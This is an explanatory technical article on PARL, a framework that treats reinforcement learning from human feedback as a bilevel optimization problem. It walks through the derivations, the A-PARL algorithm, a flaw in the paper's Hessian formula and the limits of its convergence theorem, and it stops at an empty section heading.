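# PARL: Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback as a Bilevel Optimization Problem

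## What problem does PARL address, and how does it formulate RLHF?

PARL is a mathematical framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training an AI system on people's choices between samples of its behavior. Souradip Chakraborty of the University of Maryland and six coauthors posted a first version in August 2023 and presented the finished paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In RLHF, people's comparisons shape the system's behavior, which in turn supplies the samples that people compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual training procedure neglects part of this loop, and they rewrite RLHF as two nested optimization problems to account for it.

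### Policies, rewards and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi_\theta$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Its parameters $\theta$ are typically the weights of a neural network. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected return.

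All of this presupposes a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. A self-driving car whose reward depends only on how soon it arrives may learn to ignore safety. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead. Alongside the policy they kept a reward model, a second network $r_\nu$ with parameters $\nu$ that scores states and actions, and they ran three processes in a loop:

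1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total reward that the reward model assigns.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from those trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better one.
3. Supervised learning refits $\nu$ to all the comparisons collected so far, and the new reward model goes back to the policy.

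Refitting requires some link between scores and choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write $R_\nu(\tau)$ for the total reward that the model assigns to a trajectory. The probability that a person prefers $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$ is then

$$P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\nu(\tau_0) - R_\nu(\tau_1))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings similarly relate a gap in points to a chance of winning. The refitting step searches for the $\nu$ that makes people's actual choices most probable.

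On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method needed only 700 comparisons to train an agent that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

### What the authors object to

Chakraborty and colleagues slightly idealize the loop. Training runs until it reaches $\theta^*(\nu)$, the best policy for the current reward model. People then compare that policy's trajectories, and their comparisons form a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The refitting step chooses a new $\nu$ by minimizing the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$.

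PARL objects that the refitting treats $\mathcal{D}$ as given, although $\mathcal{D}$ came from the policy $\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}$, which depends on $\nu$. A different $\nu$ would have led to a different policy, so people would have seen different trajectories and the average would run over different comparisons. PARL states that the existing pipeline "completely ignores" this dependence, "which results in an incorrect objective to learn a reward parameter". According to PARL, this error causes what it calls policy misalignment, the observed performance gap between existing methods and an agent trained on the true reward.

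### The general problem

PARL replaces the loop with a bilevel problem, an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second one:

$$\max_{\nu}\; G(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; V(\nu, \theta).$$

The right-hand part is the lower level. It is ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward model. $V(\nu, \theta)$ is the policy's expected return: the discounted sum $r_\nu(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r_\nu(s_1, a_1) + \dots$ over an episode of $H_\ell$ steps, averaged over the randomness of both the policy and the environment. The authors assume that each $\nu$ has exactly one best $\theta$, since otherwise $\theta^*(\nu)$ would not be a well-defined function. The left-hand part is the upper level, which chooses $\nu$ by judging the policy that $\nu$ leads to. Its objective has the form

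$$G(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)) = \sum_{\tau} U_\nu(\tau)\, \rho(\tau; \theta^*(\nu)) + Z(\nu).$$

Here $U_\nu(\tau)$ is the system designer's score for a trajectory, and $\rho(\tau;\theta^*(\nu))$ is the probability that the trained policy produces that trajectory. This probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each resulting state. The sum is therefore the trained policy's average score. $Z(\nu)$ is a regularizer, a term that depends only on the reward parameters and can, for instance, discourage extreme values.

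Nothing in this form requires the score to come from human comparisons. In an appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to taxation. A government sets an income tax rate $x$ and a consumption tax rate $y_i$ for each good $i$, and these rates together make up $\nu$. A household is the agent. Its state $s_h$ is its accumulated assets, and at each step $h$ it chooses how many hours $n_h$ to work and how much $c_{i,h}$ of each good to consume. With wage $w$, assets follow

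$$s_{h+1} = s_h + (1-x)\,w\,n_h - \sum_i c_{i,h}.$$

At the lower level, the household maximizes a reward with a term for assets and a term for consumption at after-tax prices, minus a cost that grows with the square of hours worked. At the upper level, the government maximizes social welfare summed over time, and welfare at each step combines the household's assets, its consumption and the logarithm of a term built from tax revenue. The tax rates appear in the welfare formula, but the formula is fixed before the optimization begins. The government only has to find the rates that maximize welfare, given how households respond to them.

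### The RLHF case

For RLHF, the authors put the Bradley-Terry model into the upper level:

$$\max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, y \log P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) + (1-y)\log P_\nu(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) \,\right],$$

with the same lower level as before. Both trajectories come from the trained policy $\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}$. The label $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 if the person prefers $\tau_1$. It follows a distribution $h(y \mid \tau_0, \tau_1)$ that describes how people answer, which nobody knows and which the designer sees only through samples. For any one comparison, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero, and the other is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual answer. A perfect prediction scores 0 and everything else scores below it.

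Fitting this into the general form requires treating a pair of trajectories and its label as a single draw. The bracketed expression then takes the place of $U_\nu$, and $Z$ drops out.

RLHF resembles the tax problem less closely than the shared notation suggests. In the tax problem, the parameters are the government's policy instruments, and its welfare formula measures the results. In RLHF, the parameters $\nu$ define the reward used to train the policy and also produce the predictions that the upper level scores. The only outside information is the label $y$. The upper level measures how well the reward model predicts people's answers about the policy's behavior, not how much people like that behavior.

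### Fresh data and the missing derivative

The complaint that RLHF ignores where its data come from can mean two things, and the paper runs them together.

One is that the comparisons are out of date. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, and the agent performed poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the problem in statistical terms. It starts from a reward model that fits human judgments as well as possible on an early policy's trajectories. As the policy moves away from those trajectories, the model stops being the best fit, and if no setting of its parameters can match human judgment exactly, even unlimited early data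 will not fix this. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method already did.

The other meaning concerns a derivative. Chakraborty and colleagues list two elements as missing from existing RLHF: an average over trajectories from the current policy, and the rate at which that policy changes with $\nu$. Iterated RLHF does have the former, if only roughly, because its database also keeps clips from older policies. It really does lack the latter. Write $z$ for one draw (two trajectories and a label) and $f_\nu(z)$ for the bracket above. The product rule gives

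$$\frac{dG}{d\nu} = \sum_z \rho(z;\theta^*(\nu))\, \nabla_\nu f_\nu(z) \;+\; \sum_z f_\nu(z)\, \nabla_\nu\, \rho(z;\theta^*(\nu)).$$

The left-hand sum measures how a change in $\nu$ would improve predictions on the current comparisons, and the right-hand sum measures how it would alter which comparisons appear. Ordinary refitting uses only the left-hand sum. Collecting new data after every round updates the probabilities $\rho$ but doesn't provide their derivatives with respect to $\nu$. Computing those derivatives requires working out how the trained policy would respond to a new reward. PARL's algorithm, A-PARL, does this using second derivatives of the policy's expected return.

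A tax example that is not from the paper, and is much simpler than the paper's own, illustrates the difference. Suppose the wage is 1 and a household facing an income tax rate $x$ works $1-x$ hours, so that revenue is $x(1-x)$. A planner surveys working hours every year and then treats them as fixed. With hours fixed, each unit of tax appears to add $1-x$ in revenue, so the planner raises the rate. The next survey shows fewer hours, but the calculated gain is still positive, so the planner raises the rate again. It climbs toward 100%, where revenue is zero. A planner with equally current data who includes the household's response calculates a slope of $1-2x$ instead, stops at 50%, and collects revenue of 1/4. The example overstates the case for differentiating through the response in RLHF, because revenue is worth having in itself, while the RLHF objective scores predictions.

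The derivative that standard RLHF omits depends on whether the reward model or the policy is at the upper level. A later paper, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), puts the policy there and lets the reward model adapt to it. The omitted term is then the effect of the policy's outputs on the reward model's future parameters. The paper describes PARL as computing its derivative under the reverse ordering, with the reward model at the upper level.

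### Why standard bilevel methods do not fit

Much of the literature on bilevel optimization allows for random data, but the standard stochastic version assumes that the distribution of the upper level's data is fixed. A typical case is tuning a classifier's setting on a fixed validation set, where retraining the classifier changes the loss on each example but not the examples themselves. The right-hand sum in the derivative above is then zero. In PARL, the solution of the lower level generates the upper level's data, so the sum remains and the standard algorithms do not apply without modification. *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, a later work on algorithms for such problems, also distinguishes RLHF from the static objectives that earlier bilevel methods were built for.

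Chakraborty and colleagues name one exception, Lu's *Bilevel Optimization with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2023), which studies problems where the data at each level depend on the decision made at the other. The paper includes applications to meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly to new tasks) but not to reinforcement learning.

Lu's work belongs to the study of performative prediction, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts, as a traffic forecast changes traffic. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, so that retraining would return the same model. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property implies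 the other in general. In the worked example, a tax rate of 100% is stable and a rate of 50% is optimal.

RLHF that refits on fresh comparisons each round can settle only at a stable point. PARL uses its extra derivative to search for an optimal point. Lu studies bilevel problems in the same setting as PARL and defines both kinds of point, but the algorithms in that paper converge to stable points. The paper also bounds the distance between stable and optimal points, and this bound shrinks as the data become less sensitive to the decisions.

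### From principals to human feedback

The project began with a framing from economics, not with human feedback. *Aligning Agent Policy with Principal Interests* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), presented at an ICML workshop, considered a principal, such as a regulator, that designs incentives for an agent with its own goals. (The conference website lists the paper as *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL*.) The tax problem was in the main text. In the general formula, the designer's score was $U(\tau)$, without $\nu$.

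The arXiv version of August 3, 2023, titled *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*, had an abstract about taxes, robot navigation and energy use that did not mention human comparisons. The October 8 version changed the title to *PARL: A Unified Framework for Policy Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, and its abstract introduced preference-based feedback and experiments in robot control. The revision of April 30, 2024 added "from Human Feedback" to the title. By then, the tax problem had moved to the appendix, and the score had become $U_\nu(\tau)$, as RLHF requires.

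In that last revision, Chakraborty and colleagues also added a sentence to the abstract stating that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel optimization problem. The ICLR 2024 abstract makes the same claim. But at NeurIPS 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues had already presented *Meta-Reward-Net*, which trains a reward model on human preferences with two nested levels, and they too believed they were the first to bring bilevel optimization to preference-based reinforcement learning. Their lower level trains a Q-function, an estimate of future return, on the current reward model, and their upper level adjusts the reward according to how well that Q-function predicts the human labels. PARL does not cite the paper. The derivative in *Meta-Reward-Net* treats the labeled comparisons as a fixed set, however, while their dependence on the reward is the point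 that matters most to Chakraborty and colleagues. It would therefore be easier to defend the narrower claim that PARL was the first to write RLHF as a bilevel problem in which the comparisons shift with the reward.

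## How does A-PARL compute its updates?

A-PARL is a gradient method. It trains a policy on the current reward model, estimates how the upper-level objective $G$ would change with the reward parameters $\nu$, and moves $\nu$ a small step in the direction that raises $G$. To do this, it estimates the hypergradient, which is the full derivative of $G$ with respect to $\nu$, including the effect of $\nu$ on the trained policy. That effect is hard to estimate because there is usually no formula for the trained policy $\theta^*(\nu)$, only a training procedure.

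### The fitting term and the trajectory term

In the RLHF case, the product rule has already split the derivative of $G$ into two sums. The right-hand sum contains $\nabla_\nu\,\rho(z;\theta^*(\nu))$, the derivative of a probability, which nobody can estimate by simply averaging over samples. Chakraborty and colleagues remove the difficulty with a standard identity, $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\rho$. Both sums then become averages over comparisons that the trained policy actually produces:

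$$\frac{dG}{d\nu} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\nu f_\nu(z)\right]}_{\text{fitting term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[f_\nu(z)\,\nabla_\nu \log\rho(z;\theta^*(\nu))\right]}_{\text{trajectory term}}.$$

The fitting term, the only one that ordinary RLHF uses, simplifies for the Bradley-Terry model to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(y - P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1)\big)\big(\nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_0) - \nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_1)\big)\right].$$

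If a person prefers $\tau_0$ and the model gave that answer a probability of 70%, the update widens the gap between the two rewards with weight 0.3. At 99%, the weight is 0.01. The fitting term averages to zero once the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of people's answers.

The trajectory term looks as if it needs a model of the environment, since $\rho$ includes the probability of every state transition. But the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and most of the sum does not depend on $\nu$. Changing the reward model doesn't change the starting state, the physics of the environment, or how a person would answer when shown a given pair. Only the policy's action probabilities remain:

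$$\nabla_\nu \log\rho(z;\theta^*(\nu)) = \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\tau_0,\,\tau_1} \nabla_\nu \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a \mid s).$$

Ordinary policy-gradient methods use the same technique to learn without a model of the environment. In the August 2023 version of the paper, the designer's score did not yet depend on $\nu$, so the hypergradient consisted only of the trajectory term and the regularizer's contribution.

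The trajectory term favors reward parameters whose policies generate comparisons that the model predicts well.

### How the trained policy responds to the reward

What remains is the derivative of $\log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a \mid s)$ in $\nu$. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\nabla_\nu \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a \mid s) = \nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a \mid s).$$

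The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, known as the score, is easy to compute by backpropagation. The factor $\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)$ is a matrix with one row for each reward parameter and one column for each policy parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one parameter of the trained policy changes with one reward parameter. Computing this matrix by brute force would require changing each reward parameter slightly in turn and retraining the policy each time.

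Implicit differentiation avoids the retraining. At the best policy, the expected return $V$ has zero slope in $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)) = 0.$$

This holds for every $\nu$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\nu$ changes, and its derivative in $\nu$ must be zero too. Now $\nu$ enters the expression twice, once directly through the reward and once through $\theta^*(\nu)$. Differentiating both gives

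$$\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V + \nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)\,\nabla^2_\theta V = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu) = -\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\left[\nabla^2_\theta V\right]^{-1}.$$

The mixed second derivative $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V$ measures how much a change in reward changes the slope at the old optimum. The Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta V$ measures how quickly the slope changes as the policy moves. Together they determine how far the policy must move before the slope is zero again. The flatter the peak, the further the optimum can move for the same change in slope. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, it has no inverse and the formula fails.

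Putting the pieces together gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dG}{d\nu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\nu f_\nu(z)\right] - \nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\left[\nabla^2_\theta V\right]^{-1} w, \qquad w = \mathbb{E}\Big[f_\nu(z)\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\tau_0,\,\tau_1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a \mid s)\Big].$$

### A worked example with two actions

This example is small enough to work out by hand and is not from the paper. There is one state and one step. Action A has reward $\nu$ and action B has reward 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function.

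As it stands, the expected return is $\nu p$. For any positive $\nu$ it keeps rising as $\theta$ grows, so no finite $\theta$ is best and there is no optimum to differentiate. An entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice random, fixes this. PARL's lower level has no such bonus, although soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains the policies in its experiments, does. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$,

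$$V = \nu p + \lambda\left[-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)\right].$$

Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$ and $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta$, the slope is

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(\nu - \lambda\theta),$$

which is zero at $\theta^* = \nu/\lambda$. The derivative of $\theta^*$ in $\nu$ is therefore $1/\lambda$. The implicit formula agrees: the mixed second derivative is $p(1-p)$, the Hessian at the optimum is $-\lambda p(1-p)$, and minus their ratio is $1/\lambda$.

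Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$, $\nu = 1$, and the true difference in reward, which governs people's answers, is also 1. The reward model is then exactly right. People who compare A with B choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, as the model predicts. The trained policy has $\theta^* = 2$ and chooses A with probability $p = \sigma(2) = 0.881$.

Two kinds of pair can come up:

- **Same action twice.** The totals are equal, the model gives each answer 50%, and the score is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ whatever the person says.
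- **One A and one B.** This happens with probability $2p(1-p) = 0.210$. The average score is $0.731\log 0.731 + 0.269\log 0.269 = -0.582$.

The fitting term is $0.210 \times (0.731 - 0.731) = 0$, as it should be for a correct reward model.

The trajectory term is the rate at which mixed pairs become more common as $\nu$ rises, times the advantage in score that they carry. The advantage is $-0.582 + 0.693 = 0.111$. The rate comes from the chain rule. The probability of a mixed pair changes with $p$ at the rate $2(1-2p) = -1.523$, $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p) = 0.105$, and $\theta^*$ changes with $\nu$ at the rate $1/\lambda = 2$. So the trajectory term is

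$$0.111 \times (-1.523) \times 0.105 \times 2 \approx -0.0355.$$

The hypergradient is nonzero at the true reward. A higher $\nu$ makes the policy choose A more often, so more pairs show A twice, and no one can predict the preference in those pairs better than chance. Gradient ascent from the true reward therefore lowers $\nu$. In this example, $G$ is highest near $\nu = 0.57$. This matters for any claim that the objective aligns the policy.

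### Algorithm 1

A-PARL applies the hypergradient inside two nested loops. In each round $t$, it does the following:

1. It samples trajectories from the current policy, estimates the policy gradient on the current reward model $r_{\nu_t}$, and updates $\theta$ with step size $\alpha_\ell$. It repeats this $K$ times and arrives at $\theta^K(\nu_t)$.
2. It evaluates the hypergradient with $\theta^K(\nu_t)$ in place of $\theta^*(\nu_t)$. For RLHF, this requires people's comparisons of trajectories from the policy $\pi_{\theta^K(\nu_t)}$.
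3. It changes $\nu$ by a single step with step size $\alpha_u$.

After $T$ rounds, A-PARL returns the final reward parameters and policy. The printed algorithm subtracts the hypergradient in the third step, although the problem is a maximization. The convergence proof treats both levels as minimizations, which explains the sign, but maximizing the RLHF objective as written requires adding the hypergradient.

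Substituting $\theta^K$ for $\theta^*$ affects the sampling of trajectories and also introduces error into the implicit formula. The formula was derived from a slope of exactly zero, and after a finite number of steps the slope generally isn't zero. In the two-action example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu = 1$, the correct derivative of $\theta^*$ is 2. If policy training stops at $\theta = 1$, halfway from 0 to the optimum, the formula gives 1.37. At $\theta = -1$ it gives about $-5.2$, which has the wrong sign because the return curves upward there. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the error in the hypergradient by a constant times the distance between $\theta^K$ and $\theta^*$. To shrink that distance, they increase $K$ by one each round in their proof.

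The analysis also assumes exact values for the gradients and second derivatives, but a real implementation has to estimate them by averaging over sampled trajectories. The inverse of an unbiased Hessian estimate is generally biased, so the estimate of $\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)$ can be biased even when every estimate used to compute it is unbiased.

### The cost of the inverse Hessian

For a policy with $d$ parameters, the Hessian has $d^2$ entries, and standard methods for inverting it take on the order of $d^3$ operations. The networks in PARL's locomotion experiments have 1,024 units in each hidden layer, so there are about a million weights between two such layers, and their part of the Hessian has about 1.1 trillion entries. Storing these entries at four bytes each would take over 4 terabytes, and inverting this part of the Hessian would take around $10^{18}$ operations. A-PARL would need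 a new inverse in every round.

Nobody has to build the matrix, however. The hypergradient uses the inverse only through its product with the vector $w$, and there are ways to find that product using nothing but products of the Hessian itself with vectors. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) puts the cost of such a Hessian-vector product at $O(Hd)$ for a trajectory of $H$ steps, so it grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. One simple scheme starts from some vector $\Delta$ and repeats

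$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \alpha\left(w + \nabla^2_\theta V\,\Delta\right).$$

When $\Delta$ stops changing, the bracket is zero, so $\Delta = -[\nabla^2_\theta V]^{-1}w$. Multiplying $\Delta$ by the mixed second derivative then gives the trajectory term. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (Manivannan and Venkataraman, 2026) uses a loop of this form, with the policy gradient in place of $w$, to improve the policy's own updates.

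The loop converges only if the return curves downward in every direction around the current policy. Manivannan and Venkataraman add a damping term to the Hessian to ensure this, but damping also changes the answer. If the return is almost flat in some direction, the loop needs many repetitions. This happens even in the two-action example without the entropy bonus, where the curvature shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes more certain of A. The Hessian therefore becomes harder to invert as training improves the policy.

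Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) say in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* that PARL scales poorly to policies with many parameters because of the Hessian. Their method adds an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ and replaces the inverse Hessian with an expression containing $1/\lambda$, the same factor that appears in the example.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran their experiments with TorchOpt and BOML, software libraries for differentiating through a training process, and with first-order approximations, which leave out second derivatives to save computation. The experiments therefore test an approximate version of Algorithm 1 rather than one that uses the exact hypergradient.

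### An error in the Hessian formula

The paper's formula for the Hessian, its equation 16, leaves out a term. To see this, start from the policy gradient in equation 15. Write $g_h$ for the sum of the scores up to step $h$, that is, $g_h = \sum_{j \le h} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\, g_h\Big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear in two places: in $g_h$, and in the distribution of trajectories over which the expectation runs. Differentiating only $g_h$ gives the printed formula,

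$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\, \nabla_\theta g_h\Big].$$

Differentiating the distribution as well brings in another factor of the score, by the same identity that produced the trajectory term. The scores of actions after step $h$ average to zero and drop out, which leaves

$$\nabla^2_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\left(\nabla_\theta g_h + g_h g_h^{\top}\right)\Big].$$

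Equation 16 omits the outer product $g_h g_h^{\top}$. PARL criticizes ordinary RLHF for overlooking how a distribution depends on the parameters, but this omission leaves the same dependence out of PARL's own lower level.

The two-action example, this time without the entropy bonus, shows the size of the error. The return is $V = \nu p$, so direct differentiation gives $V'' = \nu p(1-p)(1-2p)$. At $\nu = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, $p$ is 0.731 and

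$$V'' = 0.731 \times 0.269 \times (-0.462) \approx -0.091.$$

In the printed formula, only action A contributes, because B has zero reward. The second derivative of $\log p$ is $-p(1-p)$, so the formula gives

$$0.731 \times (-0.197) \approx -0.144.$$

The missing outer product is $p(1-p)^2 = 0.731 \times 0.269^2 \approx 0.053$, which is the difference between $-0.144$ and $-0.091$. Dividing by $-0.144$ instead of $-0.091$ would make the policy's calculated response more than a third too small.

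Worse, adding 1 to the reward of both actions moves the printed formula's value from $-0.144$ to $-0.340$, even though the best policy, every Bradley-Terry prediction and the true second derivative ($-0.091$) stay the same. When trajectories have equal length, people's comparisons cannot determine such a constant, so the size of A-PARL's trajectory term would depend on an arbitrary feature of the reward model.

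Manivannan and Venkataraman give the full decomposition of the policy Hessian. Equation 16 computes one part, the curvature of the log-policy weighted by expected future return. The other parts are an outer product of the scores at each step and interaction terms, which reflect how future return depends on the policy. Manivannan and Venkataraman argue for approximations that drop some of these parts, because the interaction terms are noisy and the outer product can destabilize training. Such approximations are reasonable when the Hessian only rescales a policy update, because the gradient still determines where training stops. They would be harder to defend in PARL, where the Hessian directly sets the size and direction of the trajectory term.

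This mistake is an old one in the field. In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) warned that differentiating a first-order gradient estimator again "leads to missing terms", and cited an influential 2017 paper on meta-learning as an example. To fix this, they multiply each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative is the sum of the relevant scores. Software that differentiates the resulting expression twice produces the outer product automatically.

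The implicit-derivative argument still holds despite the error, because it requires only that $\nabla^2_\theta V$ be the true Hessian and have an inverse. The corrected formula can replace equation 16. However, PARL also uses the faulty formula in a supporting argument, given in an appendix, that softmax policies have a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues as long as the features describing states and actions are suitably independent. That argument fails. Softmax policies are a common family that includes the two-action policy above. For that policy with positive $\nu$, the printed formula is never zero, but the true second derivative, $\nu p(1-p)(1-2p)$, is zero at $p = 1/2$, where the policy chooses each action with equal probability.

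## What does the O(1/T) result guarantee, and what have later proofs added?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove one main theorem about A-PARL. Under its assumptions, the squared hypergradient, averaged over $T$ reward updates, is at most a constant divided by $T$. Written for maximization, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\|\frac{dG}{d\nu}(\nu_t)\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{G_{\max}-G(\nu_0)}{\delta_1} + \frac{\delta_2 L Z}{\delta_1\,\mu}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right].$$

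Nothing in the bracket depends on $T$, so ten times as many updates make the bound ten times smaller. The first term measures how much $G$ can still improve from its starting value. The second measures the total error from stopping policy training early, where $Z$ is the largest squared distance between the policy's starting parameters and any optimum $\theta^*(\nu)$. Each policy step multiplies the remaining error by $\eta$, which is below 1. $L$ limits how fast the slope of the return changes, $\mu$ comes from an assumption about that slope, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ depend on the reward step size and the smoothness of the problem.

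### How the proof works

The proof starts from a descent inequality. If the hypergradient changes smoothly with $\nu$, a small step along an estimate of it improves $G$ unless the estimate is poor:

$$G(\nu_{t+1}) \ge G(\nu_t) + \delta_1\left\|\frac{dG}{d\nu}(\nu_t)\right\|^2 - \delta_2\left\|\theta^K(\nu_t)-\theta^*(\nu_t)\right\|^2.$$

Now add this up over all $T$ rounds. The total gain cannot exceed $G_{\max}-G(\nu_0)$, so the squared hypergradients have a bounded sum as long as the squared policy errors do. (The printed Assumption 1 limits only how the gradient changes with $\theta$, while this step also needs a limit on how it changes with $\nu$. A smoothness condition on the reward model should fill the gap.)

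The policy error distorts both the derivatives and the sampled trajectories, and standard bilevel proofs cover only the derivatives. Lemma 1 bounds the effect on the trajectories by replacing one policy with the other, one time step at a time. Each replacement shifts the trajectory distribution by at most the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, so the total shift is at most the trajectory length $H_u$ times that difference. If the action distributions differ by at most 1% in every state, the distributions of 50-step trajectories differ by at most 50%.

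Lemma 2 shows that the policy error shrinks geometrically:

$$\left\|\theta^K(\nu_t)-\theta^*(\nu_t)\right\|^2 \le \eta^K\,\frac{L Z}{\mu}.$$

This relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the distance from the best value:

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V(\nu,\theta)\right\|^2 \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\left[V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) - V(\nu,\theta)\right].$$

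A function can satisfy this without being concave. It only has to be steep wherever its value is far below the maximum, and then each gradient step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

Finally, setting $K = t+1$ makes the policy errors add up to at most a constant times $\eta + \eta^2 + \eta^3 + \dots = \eta/(1-\eta)$. Dividing this bound by $T$ gives the theorem.

### Reward updates are not samples

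In the $O(1/T)$ result, $T$ is the number of reward updates, each of which requires $K$ policy steps with fresh trajectories. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, call the result a sample complexity bound in their abstract and call $T$ the number of episodes in their introduction.

Theorem 1 implies that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward updates are enough to bring the average squared hypergradient down to $\varepsilon$. This is an iteration complexity, the number of update steps needed to reach a given accuracy. The theorem does not imply a sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment needed, because the analysis assumes exact derivatives (Remark 2) and does not count the samples needed to estimate them.

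The total number of policy steps grows faster than $T$. With $K=t+1$, it is $1+2+\dots+T = T(T+1)/2$, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 reward updates. Fewer steps would suffice, because the proof requires only that the sum of the errors stay bounded. A constant $K$ of about $\log T/\log(1/\eta)$ achieves this by making each of the $T$ errors about $1/T$. For example, if $\eta = 0.9$ and $T=1{,}000$, 66 policy steps per round are enough, or 66,000 in total. The powers of $\eta$ then sum to 0.96, compared with about 9 under $K=t+1$, so the bound is tighter with less than a seventh as many policy steps.

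Chakraborty and colleagues expect standard techniques from stochastic optimization to extend their analysis to sampled estimates. But Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* that existing bilevel proofs usually assume unbiased gradient estimates, while practical reinforcement learning introduces bias by cutting trajectories short and replacing true values with a neural network's estimates. Their method needs about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates but about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples.

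### A stationary point can be a bad one

A small hypergradient means that $\nu$ is close to a stationary point, where small changes in the reward parameters make almost no difference to $G$, but $\nu$ need not be close to the best reward. The theorem bounds an average over rounds, so at least one round has a small hypergradient. However, Algorithm 1 returns $\nu$ from the last round, where the hypergradient may not be small.

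In the two-action example with the entropy bonus, a run can converge by the theorem's criterion with a reward model that scores no better than random guessing. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a true reward difference of 1, $G$ peaks at about $-0.660$ near $\nu = 0.57$. But if $\nu$ starts above about 2.74, gradient ascent raises it forever. The reward model is then so overconfident that it scores worse than chance on pairs of different actions, so raising $\nu$ increases $G$ by making these pairs rarer. At $\nu = 4$ the policy chooses action A 99.97% of the time, nearly every pair shows A twice, and $G$ is about $-0.693$, the score for random guessing. The hypergradient there is only 0.0004 and tends to zero as $\nu$ grows, so the run meets the criterion.

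### Does policy training satisfy the assumptions?

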